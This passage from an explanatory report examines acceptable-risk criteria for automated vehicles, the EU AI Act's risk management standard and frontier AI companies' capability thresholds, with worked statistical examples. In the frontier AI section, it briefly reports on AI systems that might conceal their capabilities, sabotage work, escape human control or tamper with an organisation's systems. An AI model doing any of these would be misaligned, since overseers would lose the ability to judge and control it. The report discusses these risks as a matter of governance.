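The UN has adopted a similar test. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the new framework in June. It requires automated systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, and requires manufacturers to show that the systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)).

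The first of the two legal texts, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, decide for themselves whether to put it into national law. The second, draft UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to those members on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so in early December it was not yet in force.

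The draft global regulation set no numerical performance requirements and relied on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, describes both drafts as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring.

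Manufacturers therefore have to interpret the standard of a competent and careful human driver. In the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), British officials proposed clarifying that the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this standard. It could compare the system with a model of a reference driver, or define how a careful driver behaves. The proposal also mentions that careful driving may differ between countries.

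### What the United States leaves to companies

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes binding safety standards, but Sidley found in March 2026 that none of them regulated automated driving systems. A company whose robotaxi has a steering wheel and meets the ordinary standards can deploy it without showing NHTSA how it decided that the software was safe enough. States may require a permit, as California does.

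A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, and NHTSA has requested comments on interim guidance for commercial deployment under such exemptions. Otherwise, the agency acts mainly after problems arise. It can investigate defects and order recalls, and companies must report crashes to it. NHTSA wants to extend that reporting requirement with modifications (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

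The UN benchmark would be hard to transfer to American law, which requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. When NHTSA (2026) requested comments on the UN draft, the main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), raised concerns about the "competent and careful human driver" requirement and asked for requirements that could be assessed and verified. The law firm Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules, although the text could influence regulators and companies. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

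### How many miles would prove it?

A company could try to meet any of these criteria by driving until the statistics are convincing. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far that would be in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated car has that rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death is:

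(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the company has to drive so far without a death that a car with the human rate would have managed it only 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the company must drive roughly three times the average distance between deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same factor of three gave the 300,000 hours in the braking example.

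A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so a company can get an answer from them sooner. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, it needs only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, because the two may have different causes. A system could avoid most low-speed collisions and still fail to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway.

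Under the JRC's guidance, developers can also use evidence from sources other than driving, including simulations of many scenarios weighted by how often they occur, and replays of recorded trips with new software. They can also split the criterion into parts. If the car misses a pedestrian only when its camera and radar both fail to detect them, developers can test each sensor separately and multiply the failure rates. However, the sensors are not fully independent, because heavy rain may impair both at once.

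### Waymo's criteria and record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company described a dozen criteria for approving a new version of its software. The criteria include predicted collision risk, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules and cybersecurity. The paper gives no numerical pass marks, and the company decides whether to approve each version.

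Waymo's researchers then compared its crash record with human drivers' in a 2025 journal article. The comparison covered 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with no one in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. They calculated the human crash rates from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city Waymo drives and for injury crashes not reported to police.

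The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval was 39% to 99%, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The taxis also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By the end of 2025 the company had 170.7 million such miles and reported 92% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 35 fewer than human drivers would have had.

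This is strong evidence of a positive risk balance for injuries on those streets, but weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over 170.7 million miles, and Waymo's cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes by then. Other road users ran into the taxis in both, but there are too few cases to tell a good driver from an average one.

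The miles also come from many versions of the software. Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes the same driver drove every mile, so a company that updates its system every few weeks has to argue that the old record still applies. Waymo's results don't transfer to other companies, or to motorways and snow, where Waymo had little experience.

### Average gains and new victims

A positive risk balance can conceal a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot. If automated cars replaced them and 70 people died each year, 20 in cars and 50 on foot, the balance would be positive, but pedestrians would face more risk while passengers got the benefit. The German commission touched on this problem in its ninth rule, which says that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

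One answer is to apply the criterion to each group of road users. Independent experts working for the European Commission considered whether automated vehicles would put pedestrians and cyclists at more risk (ETSC's *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020)). Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than in conventional traffic. This makes the evidence harder to collect. Pedestrians are nearly a fifth of American road deaths, so a company that wanted to show from road driving alone that its cars were no more dangerous to pedestrians would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without killing one.

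Even comparing injury rates for each group can miss a particular danger. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's taxis had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its software to correct the fault. Nobody had reported an injury, so the problem would not have shown up in the injury statistics.

Supporters of judging safety by the overall balance of benefit and harm reply that other safety measures also create victims. Between 1990 and 2008, airbags killed nearly 300 Americans, many of them children, but saved thousands. Regulators kept the airbag requirement but changed it so that the bags would inflate with less force, or not at all, in front of a child. The example supports accepting a device that does more good than harm while continuing to look for the people it harms.

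Waiting for a better system can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared possible futures in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of them, allowing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, in some cases hundreds of thousands over 30 years. They assumed that the cars would keep improving after release and that early crashes would not lead the public to reject them.

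### Which driver is the baseline?

The average death rate for American drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. About 30% of road deaths in the United States involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers covered almost none of the miles, everyone else would have a rate of about 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for all drivers. An automated car with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober driver. Its passengers would face more risk than if they had driven sober, but much less than if they had driven drunk.

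*Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022) questions whether criteria based on average crash rates reflect acceptable risk. Surveys suggest they may not. In a study published in 2019, Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. If tolerable risk depends on society's values, a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver may not be safe enough. Defenders of criteria based on the average reply that it is the right comparison for public policy, because automated cars would replace the drivers actually on the road.

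Safety comparisons depend on the vehicle as well as the driver. American cars are on average more than 12 years old, and many lack automatic braking. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in newer cars, and found that the driverless cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo's advantage therefore remains in a comparison with newer cars, but a company with a smaller advantage could lose it. Estimates of the marginal risk of AI models also depend on the choice of baseline.

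One of Waymo's benchmarks is a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. The company's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 cases in which the modelled driver had to react to someone else's mistake. Such a driver would be far better than average, but the model avoided only 10 of the crashes, while Waymo's system avoided 12.

The model covers a driver's reactions better than earlier choices, such as how fast to drive. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Under the EU and UN rules, the manufacturer proposes which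 of these drivers to compare its car with, and the approval authority can reject its choice. In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation after the crash.

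## What do AI standards say about acceptable risk?

Like IEC 61508 and ISO 14971, AI standards have so far required or advised companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The clearest example is prEN 18228, a draft European standard that CEN and CENELEC are preparing to support the EU's AI Act. It went out for public comment in May 2026 as *AI Risk Management* (2026). Under its scope clause, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the medical device standard, has the same wording.

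A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The AI Act places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products.

### How the draft works

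Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications for employers. Clause 4 of the draft requires the company's management to have a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria. The company then sets criteria for the residual risks and, separately, for the overall residual risk of the system. It keeps the records in a risk management file, a term that CEN-CENELEC took from ISO 14971.

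The rest follows the cycle in Guide 51. The company identifies the software's intended purpose and the misuse it can foresee, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications. It looks for hazards and traces how each could lead to harm. The hazard might be training data from employers who used to favour men, and the harm would be a qualified woman losing an interview because of her sex. The company estimates and evaluates the risk, tests the system, adds controls and evaluates the remaining risk. After release it must keep collecting information.

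Suppose the software shortlists 30% of qualified men and 27% of qualified women in tests. If 10,000 of each apply, the women get 300 fewer interviews than they would at the men's rate. A company whose criterion allows a gap of five percentage points can accept the software as it is, while a company that allows one point has to keep working on it. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the test results can apply them, and the draft's scope clause gives no reason to prefer either.

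Annex D, which is informative, covers objective evidence for setting the criteria. CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something and can be obtained by observation, measurement or testing. The company might learn from such data that human recruiters produce a gap of six points, or that a competitor's software produces a gap of two, but it would still have to decide which of these figures, if either, is good enough.

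The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which has the same meaning as in ISO 14971. As with medical devices, comparison with competitors will probably limit a company's choice more than any other part of the process.

The separate criterion for overall risk matters because small disadvantages can add up. Suppose the software also gives older and disabled applicants a slightly lower chance of being shortlisted, and the company accepts each of the three disadvantages because it reduces that chance by only a tenth. If the effects multiply, an older disabled woman's chance is 30% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 22%. She is more than a quarter less likely to get an interview than an equally qualified younger, non-disabled man, although each separate risk met its criterion.

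### What the AI Act requires

The committee had no legal limit on risk to adopt. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges this or by what measure. Providers must also test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which requires them to set numbers of their own choosing.

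Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised an earlier version of this wording in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. It took the phrase from medical device law but left out the qualification that further reductions must not harm the benefit-risk ratio. As in the dispute over medical devices, the phrase set no point at which providers could stop reducing risk.

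Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected companies to stop reducing risk anyway, wherever their industry usually does, and to hide their reasons. They found a precedent in consultants who told medical device companies to put any economic analysis of risk in a separate document. They also doubted that industry practice was a sound guide for AI. Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If providers treat the practice of large companies as the state of the art, a commercial decision like this can lower the protection that other companies aim for.

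They preferred a reasonableness test, as in negligence law. A provider would weigh how likely and how severe the harm is against what a precaution costs and how much it reduces the system's usefulness. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise, because it takes account of cost but favours precaution.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged a strong objection to their proposal. Judges find it difficult to weigh costs and benefits even with constitutional authority behind them, and AI companies would do it with a financial interest in a lenient answer. The wording "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not accept cost as an excuse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino replied that someone has to do this weighing under either wording, and that regulators and affected groups should take part openly.

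The final Act contains some of what they wanted:

| Subject | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reducing risk by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Take part when relevant | Take part when relevant, but only in the preamble |
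| Weighing measures against benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

Lawmakers therefore kept Parliament's "technically feasible" but not its "reasonably". This is awkward because Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only alongside other provisions on reasonableness. Two such provisions remain elsewhere in Article 9. One limits the provider's duty to risks that it may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The other refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the Act's requirements.

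A provider could argue from these that cost is relevant to deciding which risks are acceptable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* supports a similar reading, linking acceptable residual risk in the Act to precaution, proportionality and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Courts have not had to settle the question, since the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

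In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late, but did not change Article 9. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products that already face equivalent ones under another EU law. For those products, the test of acceptable risk could come from that other law instead of the AI Act.

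### The international standards and NIST

ISO and IEC published two general standards on managing AI risk in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI, so the organisation specifies how much risk it may take in relation to its objectives. It adds that an organisation should consider its knowledge of AI and its ability to deal with any harm that occurs when it decides how much AI risk to take. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and companies can seek certification to it. The organisation must establish criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but ISO and IEC don't supply them.

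The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and use. It expected tolerances to differ between organisations and to change over time. It also acknowledged that a risk management framework may not yet be ready to use where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance.

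NIST did describe one limit, saying that if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, developers should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. It gave no probability at which a catastrophic risk counts as present.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) also criticises ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework for covering an organisation's processes but not how a model behaves in tests. An auditor could confirm that the company selling the hiring software has an impact assessment procedure without learning whether the software shortlists fewer women.

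CEN-CENELEC's draft is closer to product safety. It excludes risks faced by organisations, so a company may not treat discrimination merely as a possible lawsuit or a threat to its reputation. This is one reason why ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace the draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

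### Can a company set an acceptable level of discrimination?

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A woman who is denied a job interview because of her sex may suffer none of these. The AI Act extends the method to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, harmonised standards had never before been used to show that a product respects such rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the Joint Research Centre's view that covering these rights also creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess products.

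One difficulty is that the law does not treat all rights alike. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the ban on torture is absolute, but a law may limit the right to privacy if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions and national authorities, while most of private companies' duties come from ordinary legislation, such as equality law.

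CEN-CENELEC deals with these differences in Annex C, which is only informative. The contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows that the annex's topics include who is legally obliged to respect fundamental rights, how far the protection of a right extends, how to assess the extent of an interference, and how to establish acceptability criteria for interferences. The committee therefore holds that a provider can set such criteria for rights as well as for injuries.

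In human rights law, an interference with a right is a violation only if it is unjustified. A police camera interferes with the privacy of everyone who walks past, but it may be lawful. A criterion for acceptable interference is therefore easier to defend than one for acceptable violations. But it requires the provider to judge what is justified, which a court would otherwise decide.

EU equality law limits which risks of discrimination a company can accept. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, and in employment the law allows it only in narrow cases, such as casting a male actor in a male role. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example, a requirement to lift 30 kg would exclude more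 women than men, but could be lawful for a removals firm. A company selling hiring software can therefore weigh the risk of indirect discrimination, but it can't decide that rejecting one woman in 1,000 because of her sex is acceptable.

A provider of hiring software can decide how much uncertainty to accept about whether the software discriminates, since no test can prove that the chance is zero. Safety standards already work this way for the right to life. A pump maker that accepts one fatal overdose in a million treatments does not claim permission to kill a patient, and the patient's family can still sue. Similarly, a rejected applicant could still sue the employer under equality law even if the software met every criterion in the provider's file.

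*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) defends using numbers on similar grounds. It argues that quantifying risk is compatible with protecting rights, provided that people balance the risk to rights against the system's purpose rather than reduce risk to probability multiplied by severity. On this view, a three-point gap might be acceptable in software that finds candidates nobody would otherwise have considered, but not in software that only saves an employer a few hours of reading.

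The comparison with injuries is limited because patients and doctors usually notice a serious overdose, but a rejected applicant seldom learns why the employer rejected her. The company could collect information after release, as the draft requires, and receive no complaints while hundreds of women lose interviews. It would have to test for the gap to find it.

The benefits also go to different people. A patient accepts the risk of a pump in exchange for treatment. The rejected woman gets nothing from the time the employer saves, and an extra interview for another candidate does not compensate her.

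Even choosing how to measure bias involves a value judgement. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 4,000 of the men and 5,000 of the women are qualified. If the software shortlists 30% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, qualified men and women have equal chances. But it has shortlisted 12% of all the men and 15% of all the women. A company would find no gap if it compared only qualified applicants, but would find that men do worse if it compared all applicants. Another draft in the series, prEN 18283, defines measures of bias, which could narrow this choice.

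A public authority can set a number for discrimination. In 1978, American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring test would generally count as evidence of adverse impact if it selected one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 30% of men are selected, the threshold for women is 24%. The hiring software's 27% would pass, though women would get 300 fewer interviews. The agencies meant the rule as a guide to when to look more closely, not as a permitted amount of discrimination, and a smaller gap could still be unlawful. A provider could likewise use its own criterion as a trigger for further work.

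The critics' main concern is who makes these decisions. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that standards bodies consist mainly of technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights, and may lack the legitimacy to set standards of acceptability for human rights. They quote the Commission's own earlier statement that judging an acceptable level of risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

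In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the lawyer Ian Gauci (2025) extends the criticism to the Act itself, taking up Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag's argument that the EU uses the language of rights to manage risk. If they are right, a better annex would not solve the problem, because the Act requires a company to manage a risk to the applicant, whereas a rights law would give her a claim. The criticism is weaker where both kinds of law apply, as with sex discrimination in hiring, but she can use her claim only if she suspects that something went wrong.

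Providers may not be ready for the task either. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and users of AI in fields such as employment, education and policing, and found that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. A provider could follow every step of the draft's process and still choose a criterion that misses the harm. This is a good reason to give providers more guidance than a short informative annex, but it doesn't show that a regulator could write one criterion for hiring, policing and loans.

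### Who checks the criteria, and when

The company selling the hiring software will usually assess its own compliance. The AI Act requires assessment by a notified body for some biometric systems and for many products that already need one, such as infusion pumps, but not for most other high-risk uses. An outside reviewer might therefore first see the company's criterion for acceptable risk when a national authority investigates a complaint.

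The European Commission will review the standard before publishing a reference to it. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would assess whether the AI standards guarantee a level of protection in line with the Act's requirements. It also said it had no power to interfere in their technical content as long as they meet the legal requirements. Acceptable risk will be hard to review strictly, because Article 9 sets no level to compare the standard with.

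The reply concerned a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that says a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked for more openness in how the standards are made.

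The risk management standard is still a draft, and the committee may change any part of it, including the annex on rights. The committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. National standards bodies then collected comments, in Finland from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026) and in Germany from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

The only harmonised AI standard so far covers quality management and came out in October 2026, according to a timeline in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. The standard failed its first vote, drew 1,288 comments and appeared about nine months after its public consultation closed. At the same pace, the risk management standard would appear around August 2027. The Act's rules will apply to hiring software from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products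 from 2 August 2028. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots.

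## Can capability thresholds replace a tolerable-risk level?

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have written their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. Most of these rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon. A threshold describes what a model can do but does not set how much harm people will accept. Working out the harm an ability could cause requires estimates of how many people would try to misuse the model, how often safeguards would stop them, and how bad a successful attack would be.

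### Why developers test capabilities

Aviation regulators can compare their targets with millions of hours of flying. AI developers have no such record for the harms they worry about most, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control, and they can't safely build one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, whereas some AI accidents could be irreversible or global. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do.

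Open-ended use is another difficulty. The cycle in Guide 51 begins with a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. A company can list these for a lawnmower, but it cannot list them all for an AI model that can draft a letter, write malware or run inside thousands of products made by other firms.

Capabilities are easier to examine. Meta's framework, for example, links the automated break-in of a well-protected company network to the ability to solve complex hacking exercises at a professional level. Testers can give a model those exercises before release, but they can't test how many criminals will want to use the model.

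### What the companies' frameworks require

Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic had published its first in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that version tied each level of capability to safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". The company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise promised to act promptly to reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels" when the required safeguards weren't ready, but it did not attach a number to "acceptable".

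Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and contains four thresholds:

| Threshold | When a model or company crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
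| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress |

For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, it plans to keep blocking dangerous requests with filters, controlling who may bypass the filters, and searching for ways around them. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't specify how large an increase would be significant.

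Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that risks can never be exactly zero but that the right choices can make them "very small" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that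 nobody could build AI safely.

In 2025, OpenAI's framework had two grades of capability, High and Critical. High capability called for safeguards against misuse and theft, and at Critical the company committed to "halt further development" until it had adequate safeguards. One threshold, for AI that improves AI, was unusually precise. A model would cross it by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

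For most dangers, Google DeepMind set a single Critical Capability Level, which it associated with a "heightened risk of severe harm". For each level, it recommended a degree of security against theft, using a scale from the research institute RAND, and listed safeguards that it "may include" before release. For models that might pursue goals of their own, it called its levels exploratory and said they had no explicit risk acceptance criteria.

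OpenAI's research threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's requires twice the pace expected without AI. The two measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough. Neither company derived its multiple from a stated amount of harm, so an outsider can't tell whether either figure is too lax.

### From a capability to a risk

Five quantities connect what a model can do with the harm that results:

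- how many attempts people make each year;
- how often an attempt succeeds without AI;
- how much AI adds to the chance of success;
- what share of that added success the safeguards prevent;
- how much harm a successful attempt causes.

The first four give the yearly frequency of successful attacks:

frequency = attempts × (success without AI + added success × (1 − share stopped))

Suppose that somewhere in the world a group seriously tries to release a dangerous pathogen once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. Without AI, 5% of attempts succeed, so the baseline risk is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% a year. A new model would raise the success rate to 25% if nothing stopped the attackers, adding 4 percentage points for a total risk of 5% a year. Suppose a regulator has set the tolerable level at 2% a year.

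| Safeguards stop | Calculation | Yearly risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the added risk | 1% + 4% × 0.1 | 1.4% | Accept |
| 50% of the added risk | 1% + 4% × 0.5 | 3% | Reject |

The model is the same in both rows, so any test of its capabilities would give the same result. The verdict changes because the safeguards differ, and it would also change with the tolerable-risk level. Both versions would pass if the regulator tolerated 3%, and both would fail at 1.2%, because the safeguards would then have to stop 95% of the added risk.

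A company that uses only a capability threshold still has to decide whether safeguards that stop 50% or 90% of the added risk are enough, and in deciding, it accepts some level of risk, whether or not it calculates it. If it released the model with the weaker safeguards, it would be accepting a 3% yearly chance of disaster.

The tolerable risk depends on the size of the harm. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people, a yearly risk of 2% would mean 200 deaths a year on average. Britain's Health and Safety Executive thought society would tolerate a major disaster at most about once in 1,000 years. The invented baseline of 1% a year is already ten times that, so a regulator with that view could only limit the risk that AI adds. If it allowed AI to add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of the added risk.

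The number of attempts can also change while the model stays the same. If publicity about AI persuaded twice as many groups to try, the risk with the better safeguards would be 0.4 × (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 2.8%, and the regulator would have to reject a model it had just accepted. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies' frameworks had almost nothing about tracking such outside changes.

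### A crossed threshold with a low risk

Conversely, a company may cross a threshold while the risk stays low, as Anthropic's automated research threshold shows. That threshold requires progress at twice the usual pace. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years fit into one, and effective scale grows 81-fold. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

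In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the unredacted evidence. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

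*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an AI R&D speed-up of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold of 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

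On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Zinner reports, the company told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers the company's expected rate of progress as well as the abilities of a single model.

An early warning is useful even if the risk is still low, because the company can prepare before the danger arrives. But readers can't tell from the announcement how much danger anyone faces. Anthropic covers that in separate risk reports, which rate the risk in words. In the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026), it describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as "very unlikely". That month the company also raised its rating for a class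 of smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents (SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026)). Readers could see from the change that the risk had risen, but not how far it was from a level that Anthropic would refuse to accept.

### Deriving the threshold from a tolerance

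A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk, such as a maximum percentage-point increase that a model may cause in the yearly chance of a cyberattack doing a given amount of damage. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

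In the pathogen example, the developer would start from the 2% tolerance and work backwards. With 0.2 attempts a year, an attempt may succeed at most 10% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.10 is 2%. Attackers already succeed 5% of the time without AI, which leaves 5 points for the model. The highest added success that the developer can accept then depends on the safeguards:

| Safeguards stop | Highest added success before safeguards |
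|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 points |

The developer could then run a trial in which some volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks with the model and others attempt them without it. If the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, the developer needs safeguards that stop at least 75% of the added success. Engineers work backwards in the same way under IEC 61508 to set the reliability of a shutdown system.

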